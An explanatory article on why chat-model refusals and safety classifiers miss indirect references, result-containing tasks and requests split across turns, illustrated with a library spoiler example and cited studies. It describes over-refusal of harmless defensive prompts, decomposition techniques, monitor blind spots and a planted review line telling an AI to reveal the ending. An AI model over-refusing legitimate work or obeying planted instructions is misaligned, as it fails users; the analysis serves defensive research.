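# Indirect and split requests in computer security: why chat models' refusals miss them, and the defences

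## How chat models are made to refuse security requests

Chat models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text one small piece (a token) at a time and compute each piece from everything before it. People use them for computer security work such as reviewing code and sorting through logs after a break-in. Intruders can use the same abilities, so developers train their models to decline certain requests. A refusal here means the model's own trained decision to decline. Refusals work best when a request states its goal plainly. They are less reliable when a request is indirect, or when someone splits one goal across several requests that each look harmless. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) lists disguised and segmented requests among the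 weak points of current refusal systems. Much of this weakness comes from how models are trained to refuse.

### From a written policy to a model that declines

After its initial training on a large body of text, a language model continues whatever text it receives and has no settled habit of refusing. Developers add refusal afterwards. In the usual process, according to Linder and colleagues, the developer writes a detailed policy, people and other models produce examples that follow it, and training on those examples teaches the model to refuse or flag malicious requests. The policy is ordinary prose. According to Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, every safety-related training prompt at OpenAI belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a specification that separates safe from unsafe output.

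A training example pairs a request with the answer the developer wants. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, analysed a public set of refusals and found that most begin with a short formula, typically "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then give a reason, such as that the act is illegal or could cause injury. Few refusals are needed for training. Kim and Kim mixed 256 of them with 1,024 ordinary questions and answers and trained several small models that had no earlier instruction training. One of these, a version of Meta's Llama, then complied with only 2% of the requests in a standard set of harmful requests.

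This training step is supervised fine-tuning, which uses example requests paired with desired answers. For each token in a desired answer, the model assigns a probability p, given the request and the tokens before it. The token adds −log p to a total called the loss, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce that total. If the desired answer begins with "Sorry", for example, that word adds 0.69 to the loss when the model gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 when the probability is 0.9. The formula contains no term for harm. Training makes refusing words more likely after requests that resemble the training requests, and Xue, Qi and colleagues found in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) that this resemblance can rest on harmless cues as well as harmful ones.

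*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and others, reports that making refusals about 5% of the training examples is often enough for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. The right share seems to vary more than that suggests. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five models and tested them on 12,077 Arabic prompts. When the training data contained only refusals, three of the five models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten training steps, and the other two did so within thirty. Adding helpful examples made the models selective again. With 5% refusals in the training data, one model built for Arabic, ALLaM, refused 92% of harmful prompts, but another, Fanar, refused only 79% and needed a larger share of refusals.

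Fine-tuning shows the model one good answer at a time, whereas preference training uses comparisons between answers. *RISA* (2026) traces one version of preference training back to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In this version, people rank several outputs, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from the rankings to score answers. Reinforcement learning then shifts the chat model towards answers that score well. Another approach has the model criticise and revise its own answers, then trains it on the revisions.

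Direct preference optimisation, a newer shortcut, drops the reward model and trains the chat model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Zbib and colleagues tried it after fine-tuning, with 10,000 pairs that ranked a refusal above a harmful answer and 10,000 pairs built on harmless prompts. In one version, the harmless pairs ranked a helpful answer above a refusal. This version made Qwen 7B, a Chinese open model, less strict and Llama stricter, so each improved on one kind of prompt and got worse on the other. Qwen's refusals fell from 18.6% to 13.7% on harmless prompts and from 92.4% to 89.5% on harmful ones. Llama's rose from 22.0% to 31.3% and from 92.8% to 96.2%, respectively.

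OpenAI's method for GPT-5 ties the training more closely to the policy text. Yuan and colleagues attach the relevant policy specification to each training request and have a reasoning model use it to work out an answer. A judge model with the same specification filters out unsafe answers. They then remove the specification from the requests and fine-tune on the remaining examples, so that the trained model reasons from the policy without seeing it. In the reinforcement learning that follows, each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product of the two.

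Some invented figures show the effect of multiplying the two scores. A full answer to a forbidden request has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A curt refusal with a safety score of 1 and a helpfulness score of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.2. A refusal that gives a reason and offers a permissible alternative might get 0.6, so training makes the model more likely to respond that way.

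With all of these methods, the model's weights make a refusal likely after some inputs and unlikely after others. The model does not check requests against a list of forbidden ones. Developers can shift these probabilities with more examples, but they cannot tell in advance exactly which requests the model will refuse.

### The separate layer: safety classifiers

Partly for that reason, developers do not rely on the model alone. A safety classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and can block them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers as "smaller automated AI systems" that work during an interaction, and distinguishes them from training the model to decline and from later analysis of misuse patterns. Users may mistake a block for a refusal by the model, but the two work very differently. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, for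 instance, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes the request instead, even though Fable 5 itself might have answered it.

Because the classifier is separate from the main model, a developer can retrain it in response to a newly found gap without changing the model. The layers may also fail on different requests, so one may catch a request that another misses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, for biology, the company trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make their errors less correlated.

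OpenAI uses a two-tier blocking system for both security and biology. A fast classifier checks only whether the content touches on a sensitive subject. If it does, a slower model, which OpenAI has trained to reason about safety, compares the response with a written classification of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Some of OpenAI's classifiers monitor the main model's internal activity, rather than its words, for patterns that tend to precede harmful output, and pause the answer while another check runs.

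Either layer can judge a single message, a whole conversation or an account's history. The chat model normally receives the conversation so far along with each new message, so its refusal can in principle depend on what came earlier. The developer decides what information a classifier receives. OpenAI scans the messages in a conversation and also tracks accounts. An account that crosses a risk threshold may face closer review, tighter blocking or a ban. The company can also switch GPT-6 Astra to a stricter refusal boundary for accounts it considers higher risk, so the same question may be answered in one account and refused in another.

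### Dual use

A chat model that refused every question about weaknesses in software would be useless to the people who repair them. A maintainer who wants to fix a program and an intruder who wants to break into it may ask in the same words whether it has a flaw, and the correct answer is the same for both. Knowledge or help that serves both defenders and attackers is called dual use. Anthropic gives the example of defenders scanning their own code for vulnerabilities, an ability that could be the precursor to an attack in other hands.

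A user's stated purpose is weak evidence, because an intruder can claim to be the maintainer. Linder and colleagues therefore argue that refusals should depend on the technical content of a request instead. They would weigh how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much damage that attack could do and how much expertise the answer supplies against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests. They hold that defensive value builds up in small amounts across many users, while the worst harm comes from a few capable attackers. They present the scheme as structured expert judgement, not objective measurement, and concede that scoring requests one by one can miss a series of requests that each contribute little to an attack.

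Yes-or-no refusals suit requests that are plainly acceptable or plainly not, but they work less well for dual-use subjects. Yuan and colleagues point out that a general answer on such a subject may be safe where a detailed one is not, so under a binary rule policy writers must choose between turning away legitimate users and letting dangerous detail through. Their alternative lets the model give the general answer and withhold the detail. Somebody must still decide how much detail is too much, and developers differ on that.

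### Two errors and how to count them

A chat model can go wrong by answering a request it should refuse, which researchers often call harmful compliance, or by refusing one it should answer, which is over-refusal. Kim and Kim give an example of over-refusal in which a model declined to explain how to blow up a balloon.

How often a model refuses harmless requests is a poor predictor of how often it complies with harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 open models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032, where 0 means no correlation and 1 or −1 a perfect one). On one of their test sets, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless requests and complied harmfully with 0.30% of toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless requests but produced unsafe content for 29.71% of toxic ones. Airavata, an Indian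 model, had high rates of both errors (40.70% and 11.70%), while Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both (0.80% and 0.16%). So although tuning a given model tends to reduce one error while increasing the other, the size of that trade-off is not fixed, and some models are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The figures for harmful compliance are less reliable than those for over-refusal, because the verdicts of the two language models used as judges matched closely on over-refusal but differed substantially on which answers were harmful.

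A response that doesn't refuse a harmful prompt can still be harmless. In a hand-checked sample, Zbib and colleagues found 44 responses to harmful prompts that did not effectively refuse. Of these, 25 were harmful, and the rest were partial refusals, confused or irrelevant replies, and a few safe redirections.

Classifiers need a slightly larger vocabulary. Suppose that 1,000 requests reach a classifier, 20 of them harmful, with this result:

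| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier catches, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 18 out of 67, or about 27%.

Precision falls further as harmful requests get rarer, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. If the same classifier receives 100,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful, its 90% recall means it correctly flags 18. Its 5% false positive rate means it also wrongly flags 4,999 harmless requests. Precision is then below half of one per cent, which readers can't tell from the recall and false positive rate alone.

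The effect shows up in real data too. The test set of Zbib and colleagues holds 10,823 harmless prompts and 1,254 harmful ones, a far richer supply of harm than most services are likely to see. Before their fine-tuning, Qwen 7B refused 69.9% of the harmful prompts and 8.3% of the harmless ones, which works out at a precision of about 49%. Afterwards it refused 92.4% and 18.6%, and precision fell to about 37%. In whole numbers, the training bought roughly 280 more correct refusals at the price of about 1,100 more wrong ones. (The labels came from an automatic judge that matched human verdicts about 89% of the time, so these are approximations.)

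Most classifiers produce a score and flag whatever lies above a threshold, so all the measures so far change when someone moves the threshold. The AUC ("area under the curve") stays the same because it is the chance that a randomly picked harmful case scores above a randomly picked harmless one. For example, if two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six possible pairs. The harmful request scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. Because the AUC doesn't account for how rare harmful requests are, a classifier with an excellent AUC can still produce more false alarms than its operators can handle.

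Setting the threshold means choosing whether to tolerate more blocked benign requests or more missed harmful ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic reports that a later model, Fable 5.1, produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards still triggered more readily than those of Opus 5.

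OpenAI has published results showing a similar trade-off in biology, where the nonprofit SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

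## What makes a request indirect or split

Suppose a public library runs a chat assistant. The library's reading group is halfway through a mystery about a wrecked ship, so the librarians have told the assistant not to reveal the ending. If a reader asks who wrecked the ship, the assistant refuses to answer, but the reader could still get the answer from it in other ways.

The reader might refer back to earlier text. Say the assistant has listed five topics that reviewers discuss, and the third is the culprit's identity. The list contains no spoilers, but if the reader then writes "tell me more about the third", a full answer names the culprit.

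Or the reader might ask for something that would contain the ending, such as a letter the narrator writes to her brother a week after the last chapter, telling him what became of everyone. The reader never mentions the culprit, but a good letter would name them.

The reader might also ask several questions and combine the answers. The novel has four suspects, and its opening chapter establishes that the culprit had a key to the lamp room, spent the night on the island and is left-handed. At different times, the reader asks who had keys, who stayed on the island and who is left-handed. Each answer clears a different suspect, so only one is left after the third.

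The message about the third item and the request for a letter are indirect requests, because neither names what it would obtain. The three questions make up a split request, meaning a goal divided into several requests, none of which achieves it alone. Researchers usually call this decomposition. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) also lists contextual references and task decomposition as separate ways that a conversation can become unsafe even though each message looks harmless. The distinction matters because a judge (any person or program that decides whether a message is acceptable) has to read something different in each case.

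| Case | What the message shows by itself | What the judge must also read |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to earlier text | A pointer with no subject | The text it refers to |
| Task whose result contains the ending | A complete task that looks harmless | The answer, or a forecast of it |
| Split request | A complete question with an acceptable answer | The other questions and answers |

The assistant receives the library's rule as an instruction along with the conversation, whereas a chat model's refusals of security requests come mostly from training. The example therefore illustrates how these requests are built, but not how often a trained model would refuse them.

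### "Tell me more about the third"

A judge who reads only this message can't tell whether the third item is harmful. Suppose 10,000 people send it to various assistants, and for 10 of them the third item is something the assistant should withhold. The judge must give all 10,000 messages the same verdict. Allowing them misses all 10 harmful cases, and blocking them turns away 9,990 people whose lists were harmless. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because every message gets the same score. If ties count as half, the judge's AUC on these messages is 0.5, the same as guessing, however well the judge recognises harmful text elsewhere.

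A judge who reads the whole conversation can replace the number with the item it refers to. The message then becomes "tell me more about the identity of the culprit", a direct request that the judge can assess without guessing the reader's motives.

A judge who reads only the user's messages may not be able to tell what the user is asking for. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) calls a user's turn self-contained if the user's messages so far hold enough information to complete the task, and referential if the right response depends on content found only in the assistant's earlier messages. One of its examples of a referential turn is "Sharpen sentence 2." The library assistant wrote the list of topics, so a judge who had read only the reader's messages couldn't tell what the third item was unless the reader had pasted the list in.

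Some monitors (systems that read an interaction and flag suspected misuse) have this gap. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes designs that receive the incoming messages but never the model's replies.

Messages that depend on earlier text are also very common. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, used a language model to sort user turns from real chat logs and found that 36.4% could be answered from the current message alone, while nearly two-thirds depended on something earlier. In one log, a user who had asked for citations and references followed up with "The second one is not working." A monitor that treated every bare number as suspicious would flag a lot of ordinary conversation.

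Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of how a model responds to the same request made once by name and once by item number. The nearest study, *CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024), compared single prompts with dialogues that ended in a reference by pronoun or description. Of the five small, now outdated models tested, three gave harmful answers more often in the dialogues and two less often. It's unclear how far this result would transfer to item numbers, because a description such as "a person with this condition" still carries some meaning and a number carries none.

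A judge that sees the whole conversation may still miss the connection. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested two small open classifiers on 750 unsafe conversations from the CoSafe material and 222 ordinary chats. Qwen3Guard reached an AUC of 0.997 and Llama Guard 3 only 0.695. Mishra and colleagues matched the conversations for length because, in the original material, every unsafe conversation had three user messages and every comparison conversation had one, so message count alone separated them perfectly. The two groups still came from different collections, so a classifier might have told them apart partly by subject.

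### Tasks whose results contain the information

Reading the earlier conversation doesn't help with the narrator's letter, because the request doesn't refer to anything in it. The judge has to predict what a good letter would contain, or wait and read the letter. A safety classifier that checks answers is therefore better suited to this case than one that checks only requests.

This case has no clear boundary, since almost any task about a novel could touch on its ending. One workable test is whether the assistant could do the task properly without revealing the ending. A letter about the narrator's new flat and the weather might satisfy the reader, and the assistant could write that without giving the ending away. A summary of every chapter has to include the ending, so asking for the summary amounts to asking for the ending. In security work, it is harder to do the task and leave out the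 harmful part, because a proper repair to a program usually shows where the fault was. Requests for such repairs were at the centre of a dispute in June 2026.

Fiction raises the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave, tells Claude to weigh the importance of creative work against the possibility that someone is using it as a shield. That seems right to me as a general rule, but Claude still has to make the difficult judgement in each case.

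### How prompt injection differs

The word "indirect" already has another use in this field. In an "indirect prompt injection", the instruction comes from a third party's text, not from the user. Suppose the library assistant reads reviews that the public posts online, and somebody has planted a line in one of them telling any AI system to name the culprit. A parent who asks whether the novel would suit a twelve-year-old is then also told the ending, which the parent never wanted.

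*LocalAlign* (2026) treats the source of the command as the key distinction. In prompt injection, the malicious command sits in external data and does not come directly from the user. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) also excludes direct user instructions from indirect prompt injection. By that standard, none of the reader's three methods is an injection. Even if the numbered list came from a web page, the page would supply only the item, and the reader would still give the instruction.

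*SoK* (2026) draws the boundary differently, defining injection by how it works, as text that overrides the trusted instructions of an application or a user. It contrasts this with a jailbreak, which aims to get content that the model's safety training taught it to refuse. On this definition, a reader who typed "ignore the librarians' rule" could be attempting an injection. "Tell me more about the third" is harder to classify because it contains no competing instruction, even though a full answer would break the same rule.

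The difference affects the defence because a developer can restrict what untrusted text may cause a system to do, but can't restrict the user's messages that way without making the assistant useless. A monitor that catches one kind of request well also won't necessarily catch the other. In the benchmark that Pramod and colleagues built, one monitor detected split requests well but did little better than guessing on injections.

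### A formal definition of a split request

Pramod and colleagues define a split request in the notation of logic. Let h be a harmful or disallowed goal and let q₁ to qₖ be a user's requests. The requests form a decomposition if

q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, while qᵢ ⊭ h for every i.

The symbol ⊨ normally means "entails", but here it means "accomplishes". The requests accomplish the goal together, but no single request accomplishes it alone. In the library example, the goal h is to learn who wrecked the ship, and k is 3.

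They also describe the situation from a monitor's side. The probability of h is close to 0 given only the latest message, but it approaches 1 given the earlier conversation as well. They contrast this with direct harm, in which one message accomplishes h by itself.

Taken literally, the formula also covers the item-number case. The reader first asked for a list of topics and then for more about the third, and neither request reveals the culprit without the other. But the assistant's last answer in that case names the culprit, which makes it direct harm under the same paper's definition, since that definition applies to messages from any sender. No answer in the split case names the culprit. A classifier that reads answers one at a time could therefore catch the reply about the third item, and the letter too, but not the replies about keys, the island and left-handedness.

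The formula also remains true if the reader asks about the library's opening hours along the way. Pramod and colleagues intend this, since unrelated requests don't stop the others from achieving the goal. The formula can therefore identify a conversation as a split request without identifying which messages matter. To find those messages, Subramanian and colleagues replace one user turn with neutral text, replay the conversation and measure how far its unsafe score falls. In the library example, replacing the question about opening hours would change nothing, but replacing any of the other three would leave two suspects.

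A further weakness is that the formula treats the goal as either achieved or not. Before asking anything, the reader has a 1 in 4 chance of guessing the culprit. The first answer raises this to 1 in 3, the second to 1 in 2 and the third to certainty. After two answers the reader has made considerable progress, but under the formula the goal is still unachieved. The number of answers needed also depends on what the reader already knows. Someone who has heard from a friend that two of the suspects are innocent may need only one, so a question that is part of a split request for one person can achieve the whole goal for another.

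### Ordinary conversations that fit the formula

A student writing an essay on the novel might ask the same three questions out of interest in the characters, and then realise who did it. These questions fit the formula, although the student had no plan to find out. Such runs of questions are common. Huang and colleagues read 50 real conversations and found three main patterns, one of which was an opening text, such as a reading passage, followed by a series of questions about it.

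A teacher might prepare a study guide in stages, first the characters, then the events of the night, then an answer key. Huang and colleagues also found this pattern, as a continuous thread in which the user keeps giving feedback, for instance to fix faulty code. The teacher has a goal and divides it because people divide large jobs. The study guide counts as a split request in the formal sense only if its goal is disallowed, which can't be determined from how the teacher divided the work. Pramod and colleagues concede that nobody can list all harmful goals in advance. Dual use makes such a list even harder to write.

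The goal may also form partway through the conversation. A reader who began by asking for recommendations may become curious about the culprit after two answers and ask the third question to find out who it is. Mishra and colleagues call this intent drift and list it separately from fragmentation, their name for splitting a prohibited request into harmless-looking parts. The reader had no goal to split up at the start, but the finished conversation could match a planned one word for word.

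### Whether intent belongs in the definition

Pramod and colleagues describe a user who splits a harmful intent into parts, which suggests a plan, but their formula requires only that the requests together achieve a disallowed goal. Mishra and colleagues go further and define their broader category, conversational risk accumulation, without reference to intent. A conversation belongs to it if the conversation as a whole violates a policy, every exchange scores below a risk threshold when judged alone, and a score that takes the history into account crosses its own threshold. Anyone with a transcript and the two scoring methods can apply this definition. However, membership depends on the scoring, so if a developer improves the classifier that judges single exchanges, some conversations will drop out of the category even though their text is the same.

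Including intent separates the student from someone who set out to get round the rule. The usual term, "decomposition attack", makes it easy to call both of them attackers, which would be unfair to the student. But a judge can't observe intent directly, and the ending has been revealed whatever the intent was.

Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by asking Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to choose the response that works best as a policy. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to cause harm, because they are so dangerous. Other tasks are fine even if most people asking intend harm, because the possible harm is small. Anthropic suggests that thinking in policies can also help when users split a harmful task into parts that seem more innocuous. For the library, that would mean considering everyone who might ask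 about keys, the island and left-handedness in one conversation, and weighing the harm of spoiling a few endings against that of refusing many people who need help with essays.

A user's stated intent still counts as evidence. In Anthropic's example, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who says the knife is for killing their sister, and it may stay wary for the rest of that conversation. An earlier message can therefore change the meaning of a later one, much as the meaning of "the third" depends on what came before it.

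I think it is clearer to define a split request by what its parts achieve together, and to use intent when deciding how to respond. The drawback is that the student's questions count as a split request, so a monitor's detection of one does not by itself establish wrongdoing.

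## Why refusals follow wording more than purpose

A chat model gets its evidence about a user's purpose from text: the request, the conversation so far and any instructions from the developer. Refusals follow wording more than purpose in that they change when a user rephrases a request, even if the new version would obtain the same information for the same reason.

The usual explanation is that in most training examples, the wording of the request makes the harm clear. The model learns to associate features of those requests with refusal, including some that have nothing to do with harm. It is then less likely to refuse a request without those features, even if a full answer would be just as harmful.

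Published training data support the premise that harmful training examples tend to be single requests with obvious aims. Kim and Kim and Xue and colleagues both trained models on pairs of one request and one answer, and the harmful requests they print in their papers state their aims outright. One asks for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers, and a reader can see what is wrong with it without any earlier conversation. The premise is less certain for the largest developers' models, because their full training data are not public and may well include longer conversations.

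Evidence for the rest of the explanation comes mostly from harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. This is a weakness because the explanation is also meant to cover harmful requests that models wrongly answer.

### Missing context and unused context

A safety classifier that reads only the latest message can misjudge "tell me more about the third" because its input leaves out the earlier messages that show what "the third" refers to. Training on more single messages cannot fix this.

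The library's chat model, by contrast, receives the whole conversation, so the words "the culprit's identity" are in its input when the reader asks about the third item. If it gives the ending away, those words had too little effect on its answer. Supplying more context won't fix that, though better training might.

A researcher can tell these failures apart by adding the earlier text to the input and checking whether the verdicts improve. Even then, the verdicts depend partly on the classifier. Of the two that Mishra and colleagues tested, the weaker one had all the text that the stronger one had but made less use of it.

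Some context never reaches the model. Agents are models that carry out actions such as changing files, and whether an action is acceptable depends on the authority that someone has granted. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that the model's input doesn't contain this information, so training cannot make actions safe and a separate check must apply when the model acts. This conclusion seems slightly too strong, since a developer can describe the granted authority in the model's instructions. But a model usually can't verify a user's claim to be authorised.

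### What refusals attach to

Xue and colleagues tested whether models pick up harmless features of harmful requests. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest, which they call a refusal trigger. For example, a request about breaking into a locked filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents out of a filing cabinet "legally and securely". GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger three times, each time moving further from the original. The third version of the filing-cabinet request was only about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

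For this test, Xue and colleagues used an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 that refused very little. They fine-tuned it on the original harmful requests paired with refusals (20% of the weight in the loss) and on ordinary questions paired with answers (80%). They then measured how often it refused the harmless versions.

| Version of the request (all harmless) | Refused before training | Refused after training |
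|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed, the rest kept | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Reworded, with the same content | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| One object or action may be dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Any objects or actions may be dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% |

Refusals became less common as the requests moved away from the training data. Rewording alone made almost no difference, but refusals fell sharply when the rewriting also removed content. The model therefore seems to have based its refusals more on the subject of the requests than on their particular words. "Wording" in this field has to be understood broadly, as everything explicit in the text, including its subject.

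Xue and colleagues then changed the ordinary half of the training data. With about 22,000 general questions and answers, the fine-tuned model refused 57% of a set of everyday requests and 96% of school maths problems. With 248 harmless examples built from the triggers instead, it refused 21% and 1%, but its compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 8.0% on one test set. This is good evidence that the triggers cause wrong refusals, because teaching the model to answer them removed most of those refusals. The size of the effect may differ in commercial models, since no company would release one that refuses 96% of school maths problems.

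*Discern Truth from Falsehood* offers an account of why refusal spreads from harmful prompts to harmless ones. A training step on one prompt changes the model's weights, and so changes its output on other prompts too. To a first approximation,

ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x).

Here x is a harmful training prompt, x′ is another prompt, and ΔP is the change in the probability that the model refuses x′. K measures how similarly the model's outputs on the two prompts depend on its weights. Suppose K is scaled so that a prompt's similarity to itself is 1, and a training step on x′ itself would raise the probability of refusing x′ by 10 percentage points. A step on a prompt with a similarity of 0.8 to x′ would then raise that probability by about 8 points, and a step on one with a similarity of 0.1 would raise it by about 1 point.

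The paper estimates K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 ordinary ones and 25 that only look harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Similarity between the harmful prompts and the lookalikes was high throughout training. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore taught the model to refuse without teaching it the difference between the two groups. The probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form rose to about 10% for part of the training.

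To test whether similar internal representations cause wrong refusals, the researchers added an earlier training stage that pushes apart the model's representations of harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes. With this stage, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen complied with 71% of one set of lookalikes, up from 34%, while its rate of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 95% to 94%. Adding the same lookalikes to ordinary fine-tuning raised compliance only to 53%. The result suggests that this similarity is a cause of wrong refusals, though the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

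The wording of the refusals used in training also affects what a model refuses. Kim and Kim trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same harmful requests with different refusals. When each refusal opened with a stock sentence and then gave a reason, the model complied with only 39% of a set of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Compliance rose to 71% when they left out the stock sentence and kept the reason, and to 80% when the reason named the specific act. On two sets of harmful requests, all three versions complied with 2% to 6%.

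The stock sentence seems to make models refuse harmless requests partly because it never varies. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, compliance with the harmless lookalikes fell from 71% to 44%, although the phrase has nothing to do with safety. With a fixed opening, the model has one short string to predict, and a single striking word in the request may be enough to predict it. To predict a reason that names the act, the model has to use more of the request.

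Kim and Kim then tied the stock sentence to five individual words ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot"). They trained five models on the same 256 harmful requests, one model for each word. In each model's training data, the stock sentence appeared only in answers to requests containing that model's word. The "shoot" model then complied with 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", compared with 88% for a model trained without stock sentences. For "steal", compliance fell from 64% to 52%, and it also fell for the other three words. Some of these effects are small. With 50 questions per word, the fall for "kill" from 82% to 76% is a difference of three questions. For "money", compliance fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% in the four models trained on other words. The experiment is still valuable because only the answers differed in the training data.

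### Requests from a cyber-defence competition

Security work is a good place to study this problem because defenders and attackers share a vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the students were there to defend, so a difference in purpose can't explain why models refused some prompts and not others.

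The models refused 12.2% of the prompts (291 of them). Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often, at 19.5%, followed by GPT-4o at 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B at 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing any of 11 listed words that suggest an attack, such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. The tasks they refused most often were hardening systems against attack (43.8%) and analysing malware (34.3%), while they refused no log analysis prompts.

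The listed words can explain only a few of the refusals. The refusal rate was 30.5% for prompts with a listed word, 11.2% for prompts without one, and 12.2% overall, so only about 5% of the prompts, or roughly 120, can have contained a listed word. Those prompts account for about 37 refusals, while the other 250 or so refusals were for prompts with none of the words.

Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models had refused. A classifier that used only the listed words and any statements of authorisation reached an AUC of 0.572, little better than guessing. Another used embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings, and it reached 0.827. Among the ten prompts closest to a refused prompt, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% among the ten closest to an answered prompt. Campbell and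 colleagues conclude that refusals depend on how close a prompt's meaning is to harmful content, not on a simple check for particular words or on reasoning about intent.

This fits the results on refusal triggers, but the gap between the two AUCs exaggerates the case. A word that appears in 5% of prompts can't predict most refusals, even if it has a strong effect where it appears. The published rates imply that about 13% of refused prompts and 4% of answered ones contained a listed word, which gives an AUC of about 0.54 for the words alone. An embedding also captures any hints about purpose in the prompt, so a high AUC doesn't show that the models ignored purpose.

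Some students stated in their prompts that they had permission, for example by writing that they were on the "blue team", the usual name for the defenders in such an exercise. Models refused 21.8% of these prompts and 11.6% of the rest. After Campbell and colleagues had a language model rewrite such prompts without the statement, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them, but they didn't test either explanation.

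A model can reasonably give little weight to a claim it can't check, but becoming more likely to refuse when users explain themselves is harder to defend. The evidence that this happened is suggestive at best. The paper describes the rewritten prompts as ones that models had refused. If so, part of the fall in refusals may be chance, because a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50% for prompts with both a listed word and a statement of authorisation, comes from only about ten prompts, by the same arithmetic as before.

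The refusal labels are also rough. A program counted a response as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about a suspicious file might easily contain one of these, which would inflate the refusal rates for the subjects that seem worst affected. In a check of 200 responses, the program labelled 50% as refusals and human readers labelled 35%, and they agreed on 80% of the responses. By these figures, the readers disagreed with about 35 of the program's 100 refusals and found about five that it had missed.

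Campbell and colleagues call the prompts without listed words "semantically equivalent" to those with them, but they report results from matched rewrites only for statements of authorisation. A request that mentions a payload may be riskier than one that doesn't, so the study shows a correlation between vocabulary and refusal in real defensive work but doesn't establish cause. Kim and Kim's experiment with chosen words is better evidence of cause, although it used a much smaller model. The models in the competition study also date from 2024. Refusal rates differ in newer models and can change with the text a developer places before the conversation.

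### Findings about the inside of the model

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changed the first few words of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for instance, began 96.1% of its responses to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they compared safety-trained models with versions that had no safety training, the probabilities the models assigned to harmful text differed far more at the first few tokens than later on.

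Qi and colleagues also found that a version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model that had learned only to begin that way would therefore look almost as safe as one with full safety training. They call this shallow alignment.

The usual training methods allow a model's refusals to depend on how its answer opens. Example refusals written by people usually refuse at once, and rarely begin to help and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful text that would follow a different opening, so its tendency to produce that text goes unpenalised. Qi and colleagues reduced several known weaknesses by training on answers that begin to help and then refuse.

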